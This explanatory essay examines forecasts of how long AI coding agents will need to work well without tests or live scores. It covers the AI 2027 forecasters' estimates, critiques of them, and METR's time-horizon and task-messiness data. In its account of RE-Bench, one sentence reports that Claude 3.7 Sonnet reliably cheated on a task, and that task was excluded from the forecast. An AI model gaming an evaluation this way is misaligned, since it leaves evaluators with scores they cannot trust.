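# Forecasting when AI systems will work without external feedback

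## What external feedback is and what exactly is being forecast

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can run commands, edit files, read the results and continue for hundreds of steps without human input. Most of the evidence on how far such agents have come concerns software, and much of it comes from tasks where tests or a scoring program show the agent how well it is doing. External feedback is information about the quality of the work that reaches an agent from a source it did not build. Much ordinary work provides little of it. In *Timelines Forecast* (April 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate the effect of this difference. One input to their forecast was the feedback gap, which is how many more months of progress agents would need, once they could do tasks with external feedback, to do the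 same tasks without it. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as feedback and what "without" means.

### One project, done twice

Suppose a company wants a small program that reads its suppliers' invoices and calculates how much the company owes. In one version of the job, an AI agent gets a written specification and 200 tests, each pairing an invoice with the correct total. It writes a draft and runs the tests, and 120 pass. The 80 failures come with expected values, so the agent can find out that the program gets every invoice with a discount line wrong. It fixes the discount code and runs the tests again, and 171 pass. The pass count shows whether each edit helped, and when it reaches 200 the agent has a good reason to stop.

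In the other version, the agent gets one sentence asking for "something that tells us what we owe". It writes a draft and runs it on the invoices in the folder. The draft runs without errors and produces a total, but the agent cannot tell whether the total is right. Perhaps the company leaves out invoices that it disputes, or wants the tax shown separately. The agent can write its own tests, but they will contain the same guesses as the code. If it has mistaken credit notes for invoices, its tests will repeat the mistake and pass. When an edit changes the total, the agent cannot tell whether the change was an improvement, so it stops when the result looks finished.

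These two versions differ in two ways, because the first agent has a precise description as well as tests. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, separates these factors. Its agents build 104 real Python libraries from an empty folder and a detailed specification, and the graders then run each library's original tests, which the agents have never seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, passed 40.2% of the tests on average and completed 3 libraries. When it was shown all the tests in advance, it passed 59.4% and completed 18. Some of that gain probably came from reading the tests rather than running them, because tests also show what the code must look like, and a common failure when they were hidden was a function whose name or arguments did not match what the tests called for.

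The benchmark also shows that models have trouble deciding when to stop. Qwen3-Thinking declared the job done too early in 49% of the tasks. GPT-5 failed to declare it done in 84.5% of them, and typically stopped to wait for a user who was not there.

### Where feedback comes from, and when

The most convenient source of external feedback is a scoring program, which returns a number for the current state of the work. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it includes a scoring program that the agent can run at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic cite 25 to 37 checks an hour by agents in their forecast, against 3.4 by human experts. Unit tests are narrower, and each one returns pass or fail for one small piece of behaviour.

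A reference program is one that already does the job, so the agent can run it on any input and see the right output. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents rebuild whole programs this way, without the source code, and must match the original's output exactly. *ProgramBench* (2026) supplies only the compiled program and its documentation. Its instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), forbid the agent to look up the source code even if it recognises the program. A reference program helps only with the inputs the agent thinks to try, and *ProgramBench* describes this exploration as a key part of its difficulty.

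Human reviewers can judge things that no test covers, but their reviews take time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the maintainers of a code repository graded agents' fixes. They gave 1 to a fix they could merge as it stood, 0.75 to one with small blemishes, 0.25 to one that needed changes before merging, and 0 to one that needed fundamental rework. Each grade took about three and a half minutes, so giving an agent thirty grades an hour would require more than one full-time maintainer.

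Last, the environment reacts, as when code prints something, crashes or runs slowly. A compiler error is external feedback by the definition above, since it comes from a program that the agent did not write and shows that something is wrong. But it concerns only whether the code is valid. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. Its code considered only buildings completed that year and picked the tallest. Because the code was valid, no error message could have revealed that it answered a different question.

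Tests can also fail to check the property that matters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and software projects had accepted. Eighteen delivered the intended gain, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse. The tests that came with the fixes could not have distinguished the two groups. It therefore matters which property of the work a piece of feedback concerns.

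When feedback arrives matters as much as where it comes from. A developer can use a test suite during training to reward a model for correct answers. A client can give the suite to the agent to run as it works. Or a grader can hold the suite back until the agent has finished, so that only the grader sees the results. One suite can serve several of these purposes. For example, Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the test cases for each *MirrorCode* program so that an agent cannot pass by memorising outputs.

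Redwood Research's 2026 essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sorts tasks into three groups by who can easily check the work. In the first, the agent can check its own work. In the second, a developer can check the result for training or evaluation, but the agent can't easily check it while working. In the third, checking is hard for everybody. From heavy use, but without reported measurements, the essay's author has the impression that performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If so, feedback during the work matters more than feedback in training, and experiments that hide the tests from the agent capture most of the drop in performance.

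### The time horizon

A gap in months needs a scale of progress. The usual one is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a fitted curve gives an agent a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks that took from seconds to many hours, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted this formula to each agent's results:

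success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task (the geometric mean of the successful attempts), h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 at x = 1.39 and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, β is 1.39/1.61, or about 0.86. For an eight-hour task, log 2 − log 8 = −1.39, which times 0.86 is −1.19, and σ(−1.19) is about 0.23. So the agent should complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer,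 with no sudden drop at two hours, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles. For models released from 2019 to early 2025 it was 207 days, and growth has been faster since. Forecasts are far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from a model with a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, which gives a horizon of one working month in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. The same difference applies to the gap between agents with and without feedback. If missing feedback only divides the horizon by a constant, agents without it trail by a fixed number of doublings, but if it also slows the growth, they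 fall further behind every year.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to prevent several misreadings of the measure. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent runs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit for *MirrorCode* almost perfectly in 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The horizon also doesn't measure the share of all jobs that AI can do, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are those of capable newcomers, who can be much slower than people who know the project. On a few issues from METR's own repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers did. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could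 split them up.

A more important limit here is that METR's published time horizon mixes work with feedback and work without it, so it can't simply be used as the "with feedback" end of the gap. METR chose tasks that a program can score, partly because such tasks make a benchmark easy to run, as METR researcher David Rein explained in 2025 on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. But the program computes the score at the end, so the score doesn't help the agent during the task. Only some of METR's tasks let the agent check its answer as it works.

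Feedback can also be used to choose among several attempts, which the formula leaves out. In best-of-K, an agent makes K attempts and keeps the one with the best outside score. If every attempt at that eight-hour task had an independent 23% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. More attempts help only on the tasks where its results varied, so even many attempts would raise its success rate on these tasks from about a half to about two thirds. Without an outside score, the agent would have to guess which attempt to keep.

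### Long, vague, slow to check, or new

Discussions of "messy" or "open-ended" work tend to run four difficulties together. Each can occur more or less alone.

| Difficulty | What makes the task hard | A task with mainly this difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many steps that depend on one another | Rebuild a 16,000-line program, with the original at hand for comparison |
| Vagueness | The request omits something the agent needs | List the "top" customers, with no word on what "top" means |
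| Late or costly checks | The agent can find out whether it is right only rarely, or at a price | Work out a hidden function when every probe is expensive |
| Need for new ideas | Known methods do not suffice | Improve something that experts have already optimised, with a benchmark at hand |

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of vague instructions by taking tasks that leading models could do and deleting the goal, a constraint, the location of an input, or background knowledge. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original within three attempts. With one piece of the instructions missing, it solved 60.5%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 44.7%. When the agents could ask a simulated user questions, they regained 13 and 24 percentage points, respectively. The researchers deliberately included many deletions that made agents fail, so these drops overstate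 the effect of vagueness on a typical request. The results still show that asking the right person can recover part of the loss. Asking doesn't help with the hidden function in the table, where the instructions are complete and the probes are expensive. Kwa and colleagues found that two tasks of that type were among the hardest for their length.

The Redwood Research essay suggests that the need for new ideas is a separate difficulty from a lack of feedback. It describes using much the same agent set-up on two large software projects and an AI research task. The results were easy to check in all three. In the software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work. In the research task, which was to improve something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. These are one person's estimates from three projects, but feedback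 was plentiful in every one, so a lack of feedback cannot explain the difference.

In METR's data, messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the difficulties overlap. When a study finds that agents do badly on "real work", any of the four difficulties may be the cause, but only vagueness and costly checks are part of the feedback gap as Lifland and Jurkovic define it.

### What would count as working without feedback

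The phrase could name at least three milestones. For comparison, each is set here at an 80% success rate on projects that take a skilled person about a month.

The weakest milestone, the hidden-check milestone, removes the checks but keeps the precise specification. Agents would receive full written specifications and submit each project once, and 80% of the projects would have to pass all the hidden tests. *NL2Repo-Bench* already has this form, but with smaller projects. In its main results, from 2025, the best model completed 5 of 104 libraries.

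In the vague-request milestone, taken from *Timelines Forecast*, the agent gets no tests and only a vague, high-level description of what the project should deliver. Tests cannot establish whether it succeeded, because nobody wrote down what they should check. Instead, the people who made the requests would have to look at the finished work, without having commented on it earlier, and be willing to use it as is in 80% of cases. The milestone doesn't specify whether the agent may ask questions while it works, and *LHAW* suggests that this alone could change the result considerably. A reasonable rule is that an answer about what the client wants ("leave out disputed invoices") is part of the specification, while a comment on the draft ("this total is wrong") is external feedback. The agent can use the compiler and its error messages in either case.

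In the strongest version, agents choose what to build in an organisation whose aims shift, and they learn only from consequences that may take months to appear. This could be the no-humans milestone, and two tests in the Redwood Research essay would fit it. The first, taken from Ajeya Cotra, is parity, where a company would do better to dismiss everyone in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. The second is full automation, a stricter test where dismissing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. No company is likely to dismiss everyone to find out, so outsiders would have to judge from how much the remaining staff contribute. A failure to meet either test would also be hard to interpret, since it might come from high costs or a shortage of good ideas and have little to do with feedback.

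The choice among these milestones changes the forecast even when forecasters agree about the state of AI. *Timelines Forecast* gives median estimates of the gap that range from 3 to 18 months, all in response to the same written question. Lifland and Jurkovic each started from how much performance agents lose on RE-Bench without best-of-K, which is close to the hidden-check milestone, and scaled up from there. The forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed to the project, wrote about agents that must satisfy dozens of stakeholders with unclear and changing wishes, which is close to the no-humans milestone. Part of the spread in the estimates probably comes from forecasters interpreting the question differently.

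The vague-request milestone is the best of the three to forecast. Agents could reach the hidden-check milestone and still fail at the one-sentence invoice request, and the no-humans milestone could stay out of reach for years after the need for feedback stopped being the obstacle. Evidence on the vague-request milestone is hard to collect, though, because each data point requires a month-sized project and a person qualified to judge it.

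## Estimating the gap by judgement: the AI 2027 figures

In April 2025 no benchmark could measure the feedback gap on month-long projects, because even the best agents could do only 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore estimated the gap by judgement, as part of a larger forecast of when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Under their definition, the company could run 30 agents for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing power, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers building experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running.

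### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

Lifland puts most weight on a method that he and Jurkovic call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts at the date when agents master one benchmark. The forecasters then list what those agents still could not do, estimate how many months of progress each missing ability needs, and add up the months.

The benchmark is RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks with a live score. A score of 1 matches a reference solution. Human experts scored a median of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because an agent that makes many attempts can do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They count the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts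 and is roughly what they think the best human would average in eight hours. A curve through past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reaches 1.5 in 2026.

The agents' scores are best-of-K, with a budget of 16 hours per task. Lifland and Jurkovic allow this because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The forecast therefore starts from agents that get about as much external feedback as possible, and the feedback gap has to cover the effect of removing all of it.

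Seven gaps separate these agents from a superhuman coder. The table gives the median estimates in months.

| Gap | What agents must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of up to 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
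| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code must work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All of this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

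Each gap ends at a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before it, so agents have to cross the gaps in order. The feedback milestone, which is the source of the vague-request milestone, reads "Same as above, but without provided unit tests", and gives agents "only a vague high-level description" to work from. "Above" refers to month-long projects in large codebases, which agents must complete 80% of the time at human cost and speed. The forecasters are therefore estimating how much further agents must go once they can already do very large projects with tests and clear instructions, not how a 2025 agent would do if it lost its tests on a two-hour task.

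AI 2027 estimates the gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If AI tools speed up AI research, agents will cross a six-month gap in less than six calendar months.

The gaps are hard to separate. Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's time-horizon trend to estimate the time-horizon gap, but they suspected that METR's tasks already demand more independence from feedback than their own first milestone does. To compensate, they shortened the doubling time for that step by an amount they chose intuitively. Part of the feedback difficulty could therefore be counted in the time-horizon gap, or left out of the total, without anyone noticing.

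The feedback gap makes up 14% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 25% of FutureSearch's. It is FutureSearch's largest gap and the one on which FutureSearch disagrees most with the other two forecasters. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch treats the date of RE-Bench saturation as roughly agreed and the dispute as being about what comes afterwards.

### Lifland's six months

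Lifland estimates the gap at 6 months, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. His intuition favours a small gap because many steps within a long project are themselves vague, so an agent that can finish long, difficult projects with feedback has probably practised most of the skills that vaguer projects need. But he also reports that progress on easily scored benchmarks has repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work has been smaller than he expected. Agents might keep improving on checkable tasks largely by trying many things and keeping what works, which would help much less without external feedback.

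He turns this into numbers in three steps. First, he estimates that removing best-of-K and other feedback during the work delays agents by 1 to 18 months. For example, if agents with best-of-K reach some RE-Bench score in January and agents without it reach the same score in July, the delay is six months. Second, he estimates that removing best-of-K is only 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplies the delay by "2 to 10". Finally, he expects agents that can do massive coding projects to have already crossed 50% to 90% of the gap, so he multiplies by the remaining 10% to 50%.

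He does not show how he combined the three ranges, but the calculation can be reconstructed. The forecast treats each gap as lognormal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve and its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval. The reconstruction assumes that the three ranges are also lognormal 80% intervals and that they are independent.

| Factor | 80% interval | Median | Natural log of upper end ÷ median |
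|---|---|---|---|
| Removing best-of-K and other feedback during the work | 1 to 18 months | 4.24 months | 1.45 |
| Scaling up to very hard-to-evaluate tasks | 2 to 10 | 4.47 | 0.80 |
| Share of the gap still to cross | 10% to 50% | 22.4% | 0.80 |

The medians multiply, which gives 4.24 × 4.47 × 0.224, or about 4.2 months. The spreads combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(1.45² + 0.80² + 0.80²) ≈ 1.84

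Since e^1.84 is about 6.3, the interval runs from 4.2 ÷ 6.3 to 4.2 × 6.3, or 0.7 to 27 months. Both the median and the upper end are well below the figures Lifland states.

The likely explanation is an error in the middle factor. If removing best-of-K is 5% to 50% of the way, the multiplier should be 1/0.5 to 1/0.05, or 2 to 20. With that range, the same calculation matches Lifland's figures exactly, giving 6.0 months with an interval from 0.8 to 45. He says he had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, do the multiplication, so he probably gave it the right range and wrote down the wrong one.

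The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are still uncertain, and the final discount matters most. Without it, the median would be 4.24 × 6.32, or about 27 months. The discount reduces this to 6 by assuming that agents able to complete large projects will already have closed most of the feedback gap. Lifland gives only one reason for this assumption, that massive coding projects already involve many poor feedback loops. This reason fits poorly with his own milestones, in which the large projects that agents must master before they reach the feedback gap come with clear instructions, unit tests and other forms of ground-truth feedback. Some internal steps would still lack quick checks, because a test of the whole program can't run until most of the program exists. But agents could also pass this milestone through the trial and error that worries Lifland, and they would then have closed much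 less of the gap.

Lifland's median of 6 months also doesn't show how much of his estimate lies in the upper tail. A lognormal distribution with his interval has an average of about 21 months, over three times the median, and leaves roughly one chance in four that the gap is larger than FutureSearch's 18.3 months.

Lifland's simpler forecast, which extends METR's trend, allows for the same problem more crudely. He thinks a superhuman coder needs an 80% time horizon of about six months on real work, but he raises this to 10 years on METR's tasks. That 20-fold increase is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his doubling time of 4.5 months. He guesses that poor feedback loops are the most important reason that real work is harder, but the 19 months also cover every other difference between METR's tasks and real work, including that the people METR timed were less expert than the best engineers.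 He does not estimate how many of the months each difference accounts for, so the feedback gap could be 6 months or 12.

### Jurkovic's three months

Jurkovic also starts from best-of-K, which he thinks is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench. He guesses that this is about a third of the total gap, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. He expects agents that can handle very long projects in codebases with millions of lines to have crossed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months.

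His stated median is 3 months, half the bottom of that range, with an 80% interval from 0.5 to 18 months. His one reason for going lower is that reinforcement learning on easy-to-evaluate tasks may generalise well to other tasks, but he applies it to the lower end of the interval and doesn't explain why the median should fall so far. He calls the number "mostly an intuitive guess", and the written steps seem to have had little influence on it. They would produce about 3 months if removing best-of-K accounted for the whole gap instead of a third of it.

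Jurkovic also compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones. Success on the messier tasks lagged by 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones, which he considers more representative. Both lags are longer than his median but within his interval. He and Lifland recommend that later forecasters use METR's messiness ratings instead of this milestone or alongside it, which they had no time to do themselves.

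### FutureSearch's eighteen months

Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 18.3 months, with an 80% interval of 1.7 to 58 months. They offer reasons but no calculation, and several of those reasons suggest a smaller gap.

The forecasters regard planning as the key ability. An agent without frequent checks has to decide well in advance what to do, and they think agents that have passed the earlier milestones probably plan well already. If agents pass those milestones without learning to plan, planning could become the main obstacle to working without feedback. The forecasters doubt that human-level general planning will arrive soon where feedback is hard to get, but they find progress more plausible in coding for AI research.

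The only measurements behind the AI 2027 figures are of how often agents and human experts checked their scores on RE-Bench. Agents checked about every two minutes and human experts every 18 minutes. FutureSearch adds that much of the agents' success came from adjusting the parameters of an initial solution until the score stopped improving, a method that depends heavily on constant scoring.

These rates show that agents relied on the score, but not how much worse they would do without it. Checking took very little effort, so the agents may have checked far more often than they needed to. An experiment that limited them to three or four checks an hour would be more informative. But the agents would still have a score, as the human experts did, while the milestone removes the tests entirely. FutureSearch expects agents at this stage of the forecast to have caught up with humans in this respect,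 so the difference in checking rates cannot explain why its estimate is so high.

The remaining argument is about dozens of stakeholders with unclear and changing wishes. Agents would need memory to keep track of the trade-offs, and they would need to understand the company's overall objectives, which shift with new technology and business opportunities. A human engineer can usually deliver a month-long project from a vague brief without understanding everyone in the company, so the argument may overstate how far agents are from the milestone as written, though it could be right about how far they are from replacing the engineers.

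FutureSearch's estimate may also count some difficulties twice. *Timelines Forecast* repeats FutureSearch's reasons word for word to explain its 14.7 months of "other" gaps. Either this is a copying error and the reasons for those 14.7 months are missing, or the same difficulties account for 33 months of FutureSearch's total.

A smaller problem is that FutureSearch's interval of 1.7 to 58 months does not fit its stated median of 18.3 months. Under the forecast's rule for lognormal gaps, that interval would give a median of 9.9 months. A combination of two people's judgements need not follow that rule, but a simulation that used only the ends of the interval would have worked with a median gap about half as large as the one FutureSearch stated.

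### How much carries over from large projects

The three medians differ by a factor of six. Much of the difference comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's assumption that agents will have crossed much of the gap before they reach its starting point, through what they learn on large projects. Without a discount for that learning, Lifland's figures give about 27 months and Jurkovic's give 12 to 24, compared with FutureSearch's 18.3. Jurkovic's median is also low because he lowers his figure again after applying the discount.

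FutureSearch accepts part of this reasoning, since it also expects earlier milestones to bring better planning. The forecasters disagree about what agents would still lack. If working without feedback mostly requires planning and catching one's own mistakes, agents would have to learn much of it to build a large program. But projects with clear instructions and unit tests give little practice if it depends more on judging what an unclear request means, or whether a result is good enough when no test can settle it. None of the forecasters had measurements that could distinguish these possibilities. Lifland and Jurkovic note that benchmarks able to resolve their forecasts of the gaps did not yet exist.

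### Randaly's objections

About a week after the forecast appeared, *Comments on "AI 2027"* (Randaly, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the forecast considerably underestimates the difficulty of working without external feedback. The argument has three premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

Randaly makes the narrowest objection, that the forecast treats removing best-of-K as half of the difficulty when it is a much smaller part. This misreads at least Lifland, whose range for the share runs from 5% to 50%, with a geometric mean of about 16%. Jurkovic's figure is a third. But the share greatly affects the estimated gap, which is 1.9 months at a share of 50% and 19 months at 5%, with Lifland's other medians held fixed. A reader who agrees with Randaly that best-of-K is a small part of the problem can therefore use Lifland's method and arrive close to FutureSearch's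 estimate.

Randaly's next premise is that AI companies often optimise their models for benchmarks, so progress on work that nobody measures is slower than the scores suggest. In support, Randaly quotes Lifland's admission that benchmark progress has surprised him more than real-world impact has. If skill at vague projects improves half as fast as skill at scored ones, a gap equal to six months of progress on scored tasks would take twelve months to cross, and it would widen while the companies concentrated on scores. Jurkovic, by contrast, suggests that training on easy-to-evaluate tasks will generalise. Randaly gives no rate for the slower progress, so the objection implies that the estimate could be too low but not by how much.

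The broadest premise is that some important work may not fit into any benchmark, even one with the highest possible messiness score. Randaly borrows the term "legibility" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it to describe how outsiders make a society understandable to themselves through standard categories, uniform measures and official records. This tends to lose local, practical knowledge. Randaly expects language models, which learn from text and show their ability on objective tests, to have trouble with "illegible" work such as intuitive leaps, physical skills and judgements that depend on context.

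Some of these examples matter much more than others for a superhuman coder. Physical skills are irrelevant. Intuitive leaps matter most for choosing research directions, which Lifland and Jurkovic leave out of the definition, although engineers need some of them too. The objection is stronger for judgement that depends on context, because vague requests require it. An engineer who knows that "clean up the data pipeline" means leaving one badly written script alone, because another team depends on it, may never have written that down. Still, work that is hard to benchmark can be easy for the right person to judge. The colleague who asked for the clean-up will soon notice whether that script still runs. The legibility objection is therefore a stronger argument against training and measuring agents with automatic scores than against their ever learning to do the work.

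Randaly also made three general objections to the benchmarks and gaps method. The method combines rough guesses, so it can't support a precise date. The list of gaps is arbitrary and omits the ability to come up with new ideas. And forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people tend to discover further gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed.

Lifland replied to some of these points in the comments. He doubted that superhuman coding needs much ability to produce new ideas, and thought that AI systems already had some of it. He responded to the point about the poor record by saying it had generally been clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI far from superhuman coding, though he conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence. He also explained why the scenario was set in 2027. He did not address the objection about combining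 rough guesses, or the argument about feedback, even though that argument relies on a passage he wrote.

### Would the forecast coder need clean feedback?

The same issue came up in June 2025 in the discussion of a much longer critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025). The critique mostly attacked the curves and code behind the forecast, but titotal also saw no good way to validate the gaps, since they are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, agreed that more validation would be desirable but said it was not feasible at that point without leaving out factors that matter. That is a reasonable defence of including a feedback gap, because omitting it would amount to setting it at zero, but it does not support choosing 6 months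 over 18.

Lifland also conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model and was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. This matters more for the feedback gap than for most other gaps, because both he and Jurkovic started from the value of best-of-K on RE-Bench. Most tasks in METR's wider set give no live score, so a forecast based on them would start from agents that already work without some of this help. The remaining gap would be smaller, and forecasters would have to subtract the months attributed to best-of-K.

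METR's trend comes from fairly clean software tasks that a program can score, mostly in projects started from scratch. In a comment on titotal's critique, akash argued that if language models learn shallow methods on these tasks that don't generalise, then AI 2027 predicts a weaker kind of superhuman coder, reliable where feedback is clean but likely to struggle with open-ended work.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied the next day that this misdescribes the target. He said the forecast concerns a coder that can automate "even messy open ended research engineering tasks", and the gaps are meant to allow for the difference between such tasks and the ones METR can score. An AI that needed clean feedback wouldn't count as a superhuman coder, however good its benchmark results. Greenblatt is right about the definition, as the feedback milestone shows. So if models fail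 to generalise, the error is in the forecast's date rather than its target. He added that the adjustment "might be too small in practice", which is close to what Randaly had argued two months earlier.

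## Using task ratings: success on messy tasks, 2023 to 2025

METR had already published some messiness ratings when Lifland and Jurkovic recommended them to later forecasters. In March 2025, the month before their forecast, Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks for how closely they resembled messy real work and compared the ratings with how often agents succeeded. The agents ran on models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and a later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3. These results are now dated, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and by January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. But the March 2025 results were the first data on the question, and Jurkovic used them for his estimate.

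The ratings cover RE-Bench and HCAST, which makes up most of the rest of METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. They did not rate METR's 66 single-step exercises, which take people up to 30 seconds and are almost always solved by models since GPT-4.

### Sixteen ways for a task to be messy

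Two contractors and a researcher at METR marked whether each task had each of 16 properties. Kwa and colleagues had picked properties they expected to be common in real work and to affect how well agents perform. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has, from 0 to 16.

| Kind of difficulty | What earns a point |
|---|---|
| Knowing whether the work is good | The task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score as it works; a program alone does not decide the score; the instructions leave out something about the scoring that affects what the agent should do; work can meet the stated conditions and still miss the purpose, and graders look for this; the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
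| Costly mistakes | The agent has a limited supply of something, such as queries to a checking program; it can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake can permanently lower the best possible score; an opponent exploits weak play |
| Things happening at once | The environment changes by itself; the agent must coordinate with others, or run several processes, in real time |
| Unusual demands | The agent must find out things it could not know in advance; an unusual constraint makes the task harder; the agent must modify itself or build its own tools; it must improve its own general abilities |
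| Origin | The task represents or comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified |

Five of these properties directly concern external feedback. A task with no provided verification is most like a project without tests, although the agent can still do some work to check its own answer. Limited queries reduce feedback but don't remove it. When causes are hard to identify, the agent gets feedback but has trouble using it. METR's example is an agent tuning a distributed computer system that sometimes slows down or fails. After a failure, the agent can't easily tell whether its last change or a higher load caused it.

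The other two concern the standard that the work must meet. If a grader will weigh speed against accuracy but the instructions don't give the weights, the agent has to guess how to trade one off against the other. A question about the number of days in March 2022 gets no point for this, because knowing more about the scoring would not change what the agent does. When scoring is not purely automatic, a person can apply standards that are not in any of the task's programs.

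In the invoice project, replacing the specification and the 200 tests with a one-sentence request adds about four points, because the agent loses its checks, it no longer knows exactly what the client will look for, a person judges the result, and a program that fits the request may still be useless to the client. The other twelve properties need not change, so most of the scale measures difficulties other than missing feedback.

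Several of the properties were rare or absent in METR's tasks. A program grades every task, so hardly any can have earned the point for human judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, few involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even METR's messier tasks were less messy than that kind of research.

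### What one point costs

Kwa and colleagues separated messiness from length by using each model's fitted curve to predict its success on a task from the time the task takes people. The excess success rate is the actual success rate minus the predicted one. They fitted a straight line to the HCAST tasks, in which the excess success rate falls by 0.081 for each additional point of messiness. Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained (R² = 0.251).

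Kwa and colleagues describe the slope as a reduction of roughly 8.1% in mean success rates, which could mean percentage points or a share of the predicted rate. Their paper defines excess success both ways. The caption of the messiness plot defines it as the observed rate minus the predicted one, but a later passage on how agents' results correlate divides that difference by the predicted rate, as does the main text of the paper's early version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For a task with a predicted success rate of 60%, two extra points of messiness would leave 44% on the first definition and 50% on the second. The slope comes from the plot that the caption describes, so the better reading is that each point lowers success by roughly 8.1 percentage points.

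This line doesn't extend to real research. Going from the average score of 3.2 to a score of 15 adds 11.8 points. At 8.1 percentage points of success per point, that would lower the success rate by about 96 percentage points, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of average tasks would have a predicted success rate of minus 6%. The true relationship has to flatten somewhere, but the tasks score only between 0 and 8, so they can't show where. Kwa and colleagues offer the straight line only as a rough way to convey the size of the effect.

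A more plausible model multiplies the odds of success by a constant for each messiness point, as METR's formula does for each doubling of task length. A given change in the odds moves the success rate most when success is near 50%. At that rate, a loss of 8.1 percentage points means multiplying the odds by about 0.72, so this is the mildest effect on the odds that fits the slope. The agent that succeeds on 90% of average tasks would then succeed 58% of the time at a score of 9 and 16% at a score of 15. Both rates are at least possible, but they are extrapolations, since no task in the data scored above 8.

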